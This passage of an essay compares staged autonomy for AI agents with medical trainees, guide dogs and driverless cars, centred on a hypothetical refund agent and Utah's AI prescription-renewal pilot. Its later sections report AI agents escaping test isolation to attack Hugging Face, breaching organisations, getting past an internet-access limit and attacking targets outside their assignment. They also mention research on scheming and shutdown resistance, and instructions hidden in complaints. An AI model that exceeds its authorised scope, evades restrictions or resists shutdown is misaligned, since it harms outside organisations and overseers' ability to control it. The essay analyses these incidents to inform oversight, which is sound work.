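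Rittenberg and colleagues are also too quick to suggest that these models' errors resemble human ones, such as gaps in knowledge or lapses of judgement, because the models are probabilistic. An individual error may well look like a doctor's, but copies of a model are far more likely than doctors to make the same errors.

### When the supervisor is the weaker one

Driving instructors and senior doctors are supposed to be better at the task than their trainees. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that doctors who supervise AI will lose this advantage. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical workflows by 2030, and think doctors who correct it will then make care worse.

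*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. A 2024 analysis of 106 experiments found that pairing people with AI improved results when the people alone did better than the AI, but led to worse results than the AI alone when the AI did better. This is partly because experts tend to override advice from software even after being told it is more accurate.

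The arithmetic is simple. Suppose an agent is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer catches a share *c* of these errors but also spoils a share *f* of the correct answers. If a missed error costs *L* and a spoiled answer costs *M*, review reduces harm only if:

- c × e × L > f × (1 − e) × M

Review helps an agent that is wrong 10% of the time if the reviewer catches 80% of its errors and spoils fewer than 8.9% of its correct answers, assuming a missed error and a spoiled answer are equally harmful. If the agent is wrong only 0.1% of the time, the same reviewer can spoil no more than about one correct answer in 1,250, a rate few doctors or clerks achieve.

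Missing an error and overriding a correct decision are rarely equally harmful, however. Suppose the refund agent is wrong 0.5% of the time, each missed error costs the shop $500, and wrongly refusing a good refund costs about $40 in lost business. Clerks who catch 80% of errors then reduce the shop's losses as long as they wrongly refuse fewer than 5% of good refunds, although the shop still has to pay them. In medicine, overriding a correct diagnosis can be as harmful as missing a wrong one, so Emanuel's argument is stronger there.

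The evidence is weaker than the argument because most of it comes from simulated cases, as Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge. In one comparison, the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, quotes the cardiologist Eric Topol's objection that the claim "remains unproven" in real medicine. Two of the four authors also have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs a virtual clinic that uses AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

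The American Medical Association rejects this idea. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that doctors have to be in the loop, and that performing a diagnostic test isn't the whole of medicine. This is partly a claim about what patients are owed, so better accuracy figures wouldn't settle the disagreement.

Deskilling also complicates the comparison. If doctors who rely on AI get worse at diagnosis, the AI will overtake them sooner even if it hasn't improved. The FDA's idea of measuring systems against a median clinician has the same weakness, because that clinician's skill could decline from year to year. Hospitals could guard against this by also checking whether patients recovered, as the shop can check whether customers later dispute a decision.

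Emanuel and colleagues argue against having a weaker reviewer change an agent's individual decisions. Even if they are right, a hospital could stop that kind of review and still test the agent, audit samples of its work and withdraw its permission. Emanuel also co-wrote the April licensing proposal, which would allow care without case-by-case review but require supervised entry and a licence that expires.

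### What the shop can borrow

The shop can treat the refund agent more like a medical trainee than a learner driver. Granting permission for one task at a time suits a system with such uneven skills, and restricting its scope is useful whether or not it ever learns. Supervised work is also worth requiring, as long as the shop uses it as evidence and not as practice. Permissions can also expire or be withdrawn, as in medicine, although the expiry date should depend on the model's update schedule.

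Time served can be a reason to promote a human trainee, but not an AI agent. Six months of handling $50 refunds without problems might justify giving a human clerk a $500 limit, because the clerk has learned the job and the manager has come to know the clerk. Before giving an agent the same limit, the shop needs results from testing it on $500 refunds. The length of the agent's trial matters only because some conditions, such as the Christmas rush, may not occur for months.

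The shop also can't give the agent the same short test it gives people. When it hires a clerk, it can ask a few questions about the returns policy and rely on what the clerk learned in twenty years of growing up for the rest. With the agent, it has to test cases like the injured child and the forged photograph, and set a limit in the billing system to cover cases it didn't anticipate.

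## How far can an AI agent be treated like a trained animal?

Animal trainers, like AI developers, can't rely on the twenty years of growing up that a junior clerk has had. Trainers reward the behaviour they want, can't ask the animal for its reasons, and assess each animal before anyone depends on it. Developers also train language models partly by rewarding good outputs, and a model's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong. A working dog can therefore seem a better comparison for the refund agent than a junior clerk.

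### How a guide dog qualifies

The British charity Guide Dogs breeds about 1,300 puppies a year. *A New Metric for Quantifying the Relative Impact of Risk Factors* lists the five stages of its programme: breeding, puppy walking, early training, advanced training and partnership training. *An evidence-based decision assistance model for predicting training outcome* describes how the charity assessed 1,401 dogs. Supervisors visited each dog every month or two and completed a questionnaire about it at 5, 8 and 12 months. The dogs entered training at about 14 months on average. Those that qualified did so at about 22 months, and those that failed because of their behaviour left at about 17 months.

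The share of dogs that qualify depends on which dogs one counts. In *Concurrent and Predictive Criterion Validity of a Puppy Behaviour Questionnaire*, 171 of 261 guide dogs (65.5%) qualified, but the sample left out dogs that failed for reasons other than behaviour. At Canine Companions, an American charity whose dogs open doors and pick things up for disabled people, an average of 43% qualified over 13 years, according to *Predictive Models of Assistance Dog Training Outcomes*. *Predicting guide dog career success using machine learning and large language models* reports that many working and assistance dog programmes have failure rates of 50% to 70%.

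Some dogs also fail after qualifying. Guide Dogs withdraws about 16% of its working dogs because of their behaviour, even after people who know dogs well have assessed them for nearly two years. It withdraws another 14% because of their health. The shop should likewise expect to demote some agents that pass its tests.

Tests under working conditions may be the most useful. *Spotlight on Assistance Dogs* reviews an international comparison of training organisations, which counted a guide dog as a success if it was still working a year after training. Success was associated with in-field assessments but not with structured temperament tests of adult dogs. The organisations also differed in other ways, so the in-field assessments may not explain the success, but the result is a reason to try the refund agent on real complaints in shadow mode rather than rely on a standard benchmark.

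### Learning to disobey

At a crossing, a guide dog's handler listens to the traffic and says "forward", and the dog watches for cars that turn or run the light. The dog must refuse if crossing would be dangerous, as The Seeing Eye's *Seeing Eye Dogs* explains. Trainers call this *intelligent disobedience*. They begin teaching it once the dog can walk in harness, stop at kerbs and ignore distractions, according to Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience* (2025). They stage a hazard, such as a car that reverses unexpectedly, give the command, and reward the dog for refusing.

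Pilot Dogs' *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023) has an exercise for reinforcing this:

1. The handler waits at a quiet side road until a car approaches on the near side.
2. Just before it passes in front of them, the handler says "Forward" in an ordinary voice.
3. If the dog stays put, the handler praises it. If it starts to move, the handler holds it back and says "No, watch!"
4. Once the road is clear, the handler gives the command again and they cross.

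Without the last step, a dog that never moved would pass the test. The shop can test its agent the same way. A clerk tells it to send a refund to a bank account that somebody added to the order an hour ago, and the agent should refuse. The clerk then gives the same instruction for an account the customer has used for years, and the agent should pay.

When a guide dog refuses a command, the dog and its handler are left standing safely on the pavement, but an AI agent that refuses halfway through a job may leave a customer's refund recorded but unpaid. A shop that uses an agent therefore also has to specify how the agent should stop.

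### Clever Hans

In 1904, the horse Clever Hans was famous in Germany for tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. He could apparently also read a clock and identify composers. Many observers suspected that his trainer was signalling to him, but Hans could answer when the trainer was away, and an official inquiry concluded that his abilities were genuine. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on her 2025 NeurIPS talk.

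In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst used two controls to show that Hans had been tapping until the questioner's expression changed slightly. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, and also when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Pfungst couldn't hide the change in his own expression even when he tried.

Removing the trainer had also been a control, but it ruled out only secret signals from him. Every other questioner who knew the answer gave the same cue by accident. The shop could make a similar mistake if its clerks test the agent on fraudulent complaints and add "please look at this one carefully" to each. Switching clerks wouldn't help if the new clerk adds the same note. The shop has to remove the notes and see whether the agent still finds the fraud.

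### Detection dogs and their handlers

*Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) tested 18 police teams, each with a handler and a dog trained to find drugs or explosives. Each team searched four rooms in a church twice, for a total of 144 searches. The researchers told the handlers that each room might contain up to three target scents, and that red paper marked a scent in two of the rooms. None of the rooms contained drugs or explosives.

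One room had only the red paper, another had hidden sausage and tennis balls to attract the dogs, a third had both in the same place, and the fourth had neither. All 225 alerts that handlers reported were false. Only 21 of the 144 searches ended without an alert, according to Erowid's *False Alerts*. In the rooms with red paper, handlers reported more alerts at the paper than elsewhere. What the researchers had told the handlers affected where alerts were reported more than the sausage and tennis balls did.

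The average number of alerts didn't differ between the four conditions, although the result is often described as showing that the handlers' beliefs produced more false alerts. Paper in a room mainly changed where the alerts happened, though searches without any alert were more common in rooms without it. The handlers thought that any room might contain a scent. Without a condition in which they expected to find nothing, the experiment can't show how many of the 225 alerts were due to their expectations.

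The study also can't separate the dog's behavior from the handler's, because the handlers decided what counted as an alert. A dog may have responded to its handler's movements, or the handler may have seen an alert that the dog never gave. Lit told UC Davis (2011) that somebody should repeat the study with video.

In *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) filmed 59 teams, 20 of them professional, searching two areas with one scent each and a third with none. They told about half of the handlers that there were two scents in total and told the rest nothing. The two groups had similar rates of false alerts. In the empty area, 40% of professional handlers and 51% of amateurs called a false alert. The similarity between the groups is weak evidence against the earlier study, because the researchers didn't mislead anyone about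 where a scent was. In a survey afterwards, both groups also reported similar expectations of finding a scent in the empty area, so the information may not have changed what the handlers believed.

Researchers can prevent accidental cues by making sure nobody near the dog knows where the target is. In *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability*, neither the handler nor the chief operator knew which box held the target, and the handler turned away while the dog searched. *Cueing and Probable Cause* (Ensminger and Papet, 2011) recommends always including blank searches, in which there is nothing to find.

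For its own blank search, the shop could give the agent 50 complaints from honest customers and tell it in half of the runs that some are fraudulent. If the agent accuses more customers after the warning, a suspicious clerk could influence its decisions too. When clerks grade decisions, the shop should also hide which ones came from the agent, since a clerk who expects the agent to fail may find more fault with its work.

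A dog's test result can also depend on its handler. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, nine dogs detected less with a second handler than with their first, and three didn't work for the second handler at all. The results applied to the dog and handler together, much as the refund agent's results apply to its deployed configuration.

### What animal research adds to AI testing

Mitchell argues that AI researchers should borrow these methods from people who study animals and babies. She recommends controlling for other ways a system could have produced its answers, testing it on new variations, and studying its errors. *CheeseBench* (2026) applies the comparison more literally by giving language models tasks from published rodent experiments, with only a reward score as feedback.

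Testing a model on new variations of a task can change how capable it seems. GPT-3 had done about as well as people, or better, on puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Mitchell and Martha Lewis then changed the order of the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models in the study did much worse.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used 480 puzzles in which the solver works out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. Developers usually give models these grids as numbers, each standing for a colour. In that form, OpenAI's o3 solved about 76% of the puzzles with a programming tool, while people who saw pictures solved 73%. Going by accuracy alone, o3 matched people at this kind of reasoning.

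But the team also asked for the rule behind each answer. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern, compared with about 7% for people, so accuracy overstated how well o3 understood the puzzles when they were given as numbers. In one case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted shapes partly by the numbers that stood for their colours, though the designers had meant those numbers to be arbitrary. When the team gave o3 pictures instead of numbers, its accuracy fell to 29%. Yet it stated the intended rule for 40% of the picture puzzles, so accuracy understated how many of them it understood.

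The comparison with people is less certain. The team couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. If all of those had relied on unintended patterns, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also never saw the puzzles as numbers, so nobody knows whether they would have taken the same shortcuts. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but asking for the rule would be just as useful with them.

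In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute make a related criticism of research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When the chimpanzee Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which became famous as evidence that she could invent phrases. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repeated request for an orange. Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

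Summerfield and colleagues want AI researchers to rule out simple explanations in the same way. In one study, models gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after researchers told them to, which could just mean that models follow instructions. If a model with two conflicting instructions resists being shut down, researchers could test whether it wavers just as much between two conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend. If the refund agent keeps paying after a clerk tells it to stop, the shop should check whether the agent was also instructed to clear the queue by five o'clock. The extra payments would still be harmful, but the shop would know what to fix.

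Preferring simple explanations can also lead researchers to underrate a system. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes early tests in which dogs seemed unable to track a hidden reward that the experimenter had moved. Later work showed that the container was distracting them, and other tests suggest that dogs understand that hidden objects still exist. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober's answer to both mistakes, "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

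### Where the comparison fails

People who assess guide dogs know roughly what any dog can do, and that changes little from one generation to the next, so they don't need to test for abilities no dog has. The shop has no such knowledge of its agent's limits, and a model update or a new tool could give the agent a new ability between assessments.

Copies of the refund agent can also make the same mistake all at once, faster than a clerk could intervene, whereas a guide dog can lead only one person into the road at a time, at walking pace, with the handler holding the harness.

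Trainers can publish a crossing exercise and still use it to test dogs, because dogs can't read it. Mitchell notes that benchmark questions often get into models' training data, so a model may have seen the answers before the test. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. The shop should at least keep its test complaints off the internet.

Unlike most animals, agents can also explain, persuade, apologise and describe their own apparent limitations, as *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out. A clerk may forgive a mistake because the agent apologised well. Summerfield and colleagues add that a model can play many roles and has no single character. A trainer gets to know a dog over months of working with it, but new instructions can change how an agent behaves.

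### Kate Darling's case for animals

Kate Darling, who studies how people relate to robots, defends the animal comparison in her 2021 book *The New Breed*. She thinks comparing robots with people leads us to see robots as replacements for people and to imagine that robots could take the blame for harm. Animals offer a different precedent. People have worked with oxen, pigeons and dogs for thousands of years because those animals can do things that people can't. Societies also have long experience of deciding what owners owe when their animals hurt someone. Darling uses the animal comparison mainly to make us rely less on the human one, and doesn't claim that robots and animals are alike in every way.

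The comparison is useful for the shop because a manager who thinks of the agent as an unfamiliar animal is less likely to assume that an agent that writes polite letters will also notice an injured child. The manager is also less likely to blame the agent for a loss that the shop's own limits should have prevented.

But an ox and a farmer do different work, whereas the refund agent does the clerk's job, so the shop could replace the clerk with the agent. Darling would answer that this is the shop's choice and that the technology doesn't force it. Her precedent for liability also leaves out the supplier. Unlike a breeder, who can't change a dog after selling it, a supplier can change an agent overnight, so making only the owner pay would give the supplier too little reason to be careful.

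Thinking of the agent as a dog can also lead people to overestimate its loyalty. Some dogs won't work for a stranger, but a language model may follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a complaint. The shop needs to test for that separately.

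## What has happened when machines were given autonomy in stages?

Utah, California and OpenAI have given real systems autonomy in stages, whereas the refund agent's stages have not been put into practice. California and OpenAI have also had to withdraw autonomy after granting it.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, could renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls this the first state-approved programme in the country in which an AI can legally take part in decisions about renewals. State and federal laws don't technically allow it, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements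 and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

A patient proves their identity online and photographs a prescription label or pill bottle. The system checks whether the patient has a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If the case fits its guidelines, the system can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance at any stage. Only the amount of human review changes as the pilot advances.

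The stages appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Published accounts disagree about what the figure of 250 refers to. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a review of the first 250 patients, while Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The signed agreement specifies 250 patients in total. The state later changed the rule so that each group of drugs advances separately after its own 250 prescriptions, according to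 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The state gives no date for the change.

The new rule, which counts to 250 separately for each group of drugs, is better. The pilot began with about 190 drugs, so 250 patients with one prescription each would have given the doctors little more than one case per drug on average. With separate groups, the system can also move ahead on blood-pressure tablets while doctors still check every antidepressant renewal. But doctors may still see few renewals of a rarely prescribed drug. If one heart medicine makes up 2% of the renewals in its group, doctors will have seen only about five renewals of it when the group reaches 250.

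Reaching 250 makes a group eligible to advance, but the state still has to approve the move. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure for that decision, including how often the system approves a renewal, how often doctors agree with it and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy, but it sets no pass mark for these measures. Officials could therefore look at the results first and then decide they were good enough, a temptation the shop avoids by choosing its limit in advance. The approval rate is also an odd benchmark, since a careless system would approve more requests.

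The third stage would give the state much less information than the first two. Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes a serious mistake in 1% of them. A 5% sample has only about a 40% chance of including any of those ten mistakes, and a 10% sample has about a 65% chance. Doctors might also not see a mistake until up to a month later. Reviewing afterwards is less dangerous for prescriptions than for refunds, because a doctor can phone a patient and stop a 90-day prescription on the third day, but for some drugs three days is long enough to do harm.

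### What the 99.2% figure measured

Before the pilot, Doctronic told the state that its AI's treatment plan had matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 remote urgent-care appointments. The patients in those appointments had new complaints. Deciding how to treat a sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner, so the figure is little help in estimating how often the system would renew a drug wrongly.

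It was also a generous measure. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases, so in at least 91 of the 500, the plans matched even though the diagnoses differed. That may be harmless, because many minor infections call for the same advice, but a matching plan isn't necessarily right. Experts who reviewed the cases with different diagnoses judged the AI's performance better in 36.1% of them. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study.

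### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. For every 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

| What the system did | What the reviewing doctor thought | Requests, of 100 |
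|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed (91% of recommendations) | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information, such as a laboratory result | 6 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Agreed that it needed one (69% of escalations) | 19 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Thought the system was too cautious | 9 |

Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the number of cases behind these percentages, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 100 requests, the true rate of agreement with the 72 recommendations could plausibly be from about 83% to 96%. With 1,000 requests, the range would narrow to between 89% and 93%.

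The state also reported a higher figure of 97%, the share of cases in which at least one of two doctors found the renewal appropriate. But the second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first hadn't approved, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. If the second doctors had also reviewed the approved renewals, they would probably have objected to some.

In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, State of Utah officials wrote that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The comparison is sensible because doctors do disagree, and it makes the 91% agreement rate look better. But agreement doesn't show whether patients were well served, since two doctors can overlook the same thing.

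They are especially likely to do so because they judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asks about black stools, a doctor reading its notes won't learn that a patient on blood thinners may be bleeding. One doctor told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he often finds a patient's history or situation has changed after six months. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to a patient's existing health record, and the state's slides list better requirements for such records among the changes it made. A reviewer who can see the record can check the AI's account against it.

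The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. The company has a financial reason to reach the third stage, because it charges $4 per renewal and a doctor must review every one until then. The doctors weren't necessarily lenient, and they held back 9% of the recommendations. But the shop would not let a supplier's staff grade the supplier's agent, and the objection to using the company's own reviewers is stronger when a drug can stop a heart.

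Most of the system's apparent errors were overly cautious. The state welcomed this caution and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it, while one of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. A version that approves more of the nine requests the system was too cautious about may also approve some of the 19 that really needed a doctor. Because tuning changes the deployed system, the first five months provide no evidence about how the new version would behave. Doctronic should have to repeat at least part of the first stage after such a change.

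### The licensing board objects

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board had learned of it only after the system went live. In its letter, the board argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision that requires somebody to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without these checks may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

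The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that doctors were still reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it didn't meet its safety benchmarks. They also pointed out that the board's role is advisory.

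The reply is convincing about the first stage, provided the reviewing doctors pay attention. It is a much weaker answer to the board's main objection, which was to renewals without a doctor's decision. Those would begin in the second stage, which the pilot is meant to reach. Leaving the board out was also a mistake, because Doctronic had said in its proposal that the pilot would give the board a chance to learn and had promised to share results with it. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the state's AI office.

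Accountability is another weak point. A licensed doctor's name goes on every renewal, but in the third stage that doctor may never have seen the case. The agreement protects doctors from certain disciplinary action if they were only the named prescriber. Patients can still sue, and the state requires companies to insure themselves or hold malpractice cover for harm involving AI. But TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility for injuries. The state later asked for changes to the company's terms.

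### What the first stage found

The most useful early discoveries were about which drugs the system should be allowed to handle. The state removed two from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets. Approval rates could not have revealed this problem, because a system can apply its guidelines correctly to a drug it shouldn't handle at all.

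After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the risk in each reported disagreement as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the state thought these weaknesses were unlikely to harm ordinary patients. The state had no solid evidence about benefits yet because it had postponed measuring most of them until later stages.

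Stanford Law School reported in March that no independent evaluation was planned. The state has since begun one, apparently in response to the criticism, but it would have been better to arrange it before the first patient used the system. Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in its first stage after seven months. The agreement expires in October 2026, and the state says that any continuation needs a new decision. Doctronic may therefore spend the whole original term with a doctor approving every prescription renewal. That would disappoint the company, but it would also show that the system wasn't being moved to the next stage just to meet a schedule.

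The pilot hasn't tested what most people are worried about, which is an AI renewing prescriptions without doctors. Headlines in January described it doing this, but all the published results come from a period when doctors approved every renewal.

Utah's later rules are stricter. On 5 October 2026 it announced three more clinical pilots and a group of outside evaluators, as Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports. The new pilots cover prescription refills, acne treatment and physical therapy for pelvic-floor problems, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). For pilots in which an AI prescribes a new treatment, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes these requirements:

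- Two independent doctors approve every prescription in the first stage.
- To advance, the AI must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, and must never miss a condition that should have stopped it.
- In the last stage, doctors check at least 10% of cases a month.
- A severe injury or critical failure returns the system to full review at once, and the company has 24 hours to report it.

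Doctronic's early results were 91% by one measure and 97% by another, so whether it would pass a 95% test depends on how approval is defined. The state should say in advance whether one doctor's approval is enough, and whether the second doctor decides without seeing the first doctor's answer.

### Driverless cars in California

California has been granting self-driving cars autonomy in stages for longer. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing with nobody at the wheel, and a third for deployment, which lets the public use the cars. A company that wants to carry passengers also needs permits from the California Public Utilities Commission, which first allows free rides and later paid ones. The agencies can also restrict a company to certain hours, streets and weather.

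Decisions to permit deployment relied heavily on what companies said about themselves. Under the rules that applied in 2023, a company seeking a deployment permit described its testing and certified that it considered the vehicles safe. The DMV could ask questions and refuse the permit, but the rules set no maximum crash rate. Companies testing in the state also reported each year how far they had driven and how often a safety driver had taken over. The number of takeovers has similar faults to the shop's correction rate, since it falls if the company chooses easier streets or tells its drivers to intervene less.

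On 10 August 2023, the commission voted three to one to let Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Until then, Cruise could charge only at night and in part of the city. City officials had opposed the expansion, and the fire department had recorded dozens of times when driverless cars obstructed emergency crews. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet during the investigation.

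The worse accident came on 2 October. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Its software had wrongly classified the accident as a side-on collision, after which pulling over would have been reasonable. A person would normally realise that somebody might be under the car. Koopman said examiners take this sort of judgement for granted in people, and its absence had not come to light in several million driverless miles.

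On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing but let it keep its permit for testing with a safety driver, moving the company back to an earlier stage. Its stated reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Officials said that Cruise had shown them video only up to the car's first stop, and that they had learned about the dragging from another agency.

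Cruise said that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, later found that employees had tried to play the video in meetings with regulators but had trouble with the internet connection, and that nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The law firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following month.

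The staging worked in that the DMV could take away most of the cars' autonomy within a day of deciding to. But the suspension came 22 days after the accident, and until then the regulator relied on the company for information about what had happened. A rule that demotes a system after a serious failure can't take effect until the regulator learns of the failure.

### Waymo's record

Waymo expanded more gradually. It opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, and to everyone in its Los Angeles service area that November. It added Austin and Atlanta in 2025. It gave employees driverless rides on motorways well before offering these rides to the public in late 2025. The shop would treat $500 refunds in much the same way, with a separate trial for riskier work.

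Waymo's results are much stronger than any available for Utah's renewals. Kusano and colleagues (2025), researchers at Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's figures to June 2025, after 96 million miles, showed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 80% fewer with any injury. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer for bodily injury. Claims are a useful check because the people who file them have a strong incentive to report a crash.

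These comparisons have weaknesses. Waymo supplies the mileage, and its researchers choose which human crashes to compare with its own. Waymo also updates its software regularly, so many versions drove the 96 million miles. Evidence on deaths is still limited, because human drivers would cause only about one death over that distance at the 2013 rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and William Widen make the separate criticism that a good average safety record isn't enough if a car drives negligently in particular situations or shifts risk onto vulnerable people. Waymo's cars in Austin later provided an example. By late November 2025, the city's school district had counted 19 times since the start of the school year that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus, including five after Waymo updated its software to address the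 problem. Waymo issued a software recall in December.

None of the Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses had hit a child, so injury rates could not have revealed the fault. The school district found out because its buses carry cameras. Every Waymo car running that software was liable to make the same mistake, whereas a human driver's mistake is limited to that driver. The first attempt at a correction didn't work, but because the cars share software, one good correction could fix the whole fleet.

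### OpenAI in 2026

AI developers also grant autonomy in stages. A company's own staff usually use a new model first, then selected outsiders, and finally the public, with different limits on what the model may do at each step. OpenAI decides on each step under its Preparedness Framework, a safety policy that sorts dangerous abilities into levels such as High and Critical.

Internal use is a stage of deployment, and it can be risky because employees may give an agent access to code and computers that no customer would get. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how OpenAI paused and then restored internal access to a long-horizon model, one meant to work on a task for a long time with little direction, before any customer was involved. OpenAI deserves credit for recognizing that a model could be too autonomous even for internal use. But it made both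 decisions itself, so outsiders had to rely on its account of why restoring access was safe.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Testing is supposed to be the most restricted stage, and the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents were involved in the test and about 700 joined the attack.

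The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. The company disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a limit on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions.

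A restricted stage protects people only if its restrictions hold. The shop can tolerate an unsupervised agent in shadow mode because the agent can't pay anyone. If somebody accidentally connects the test copy of the billing system to the real one, the agent has full autonomy while the shop believes it is running a harmless trial. The shop should therefore use ordinary software to test whether a payment can be made from inside the trial, and set up an alarm on the bank account that doesn't depend on the agent's logs.

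### Releasing one model and holding back another

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations, with ordinary customers to follow. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests and that only a small group of testers gets the full abilities. OpenAI staged both the release and the permissions, giving different users the same model with different limits.

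The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The public version has the safeguards on, and the result makes them more important, because the more capable model was also more likely to exceed its instructions.

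OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal.

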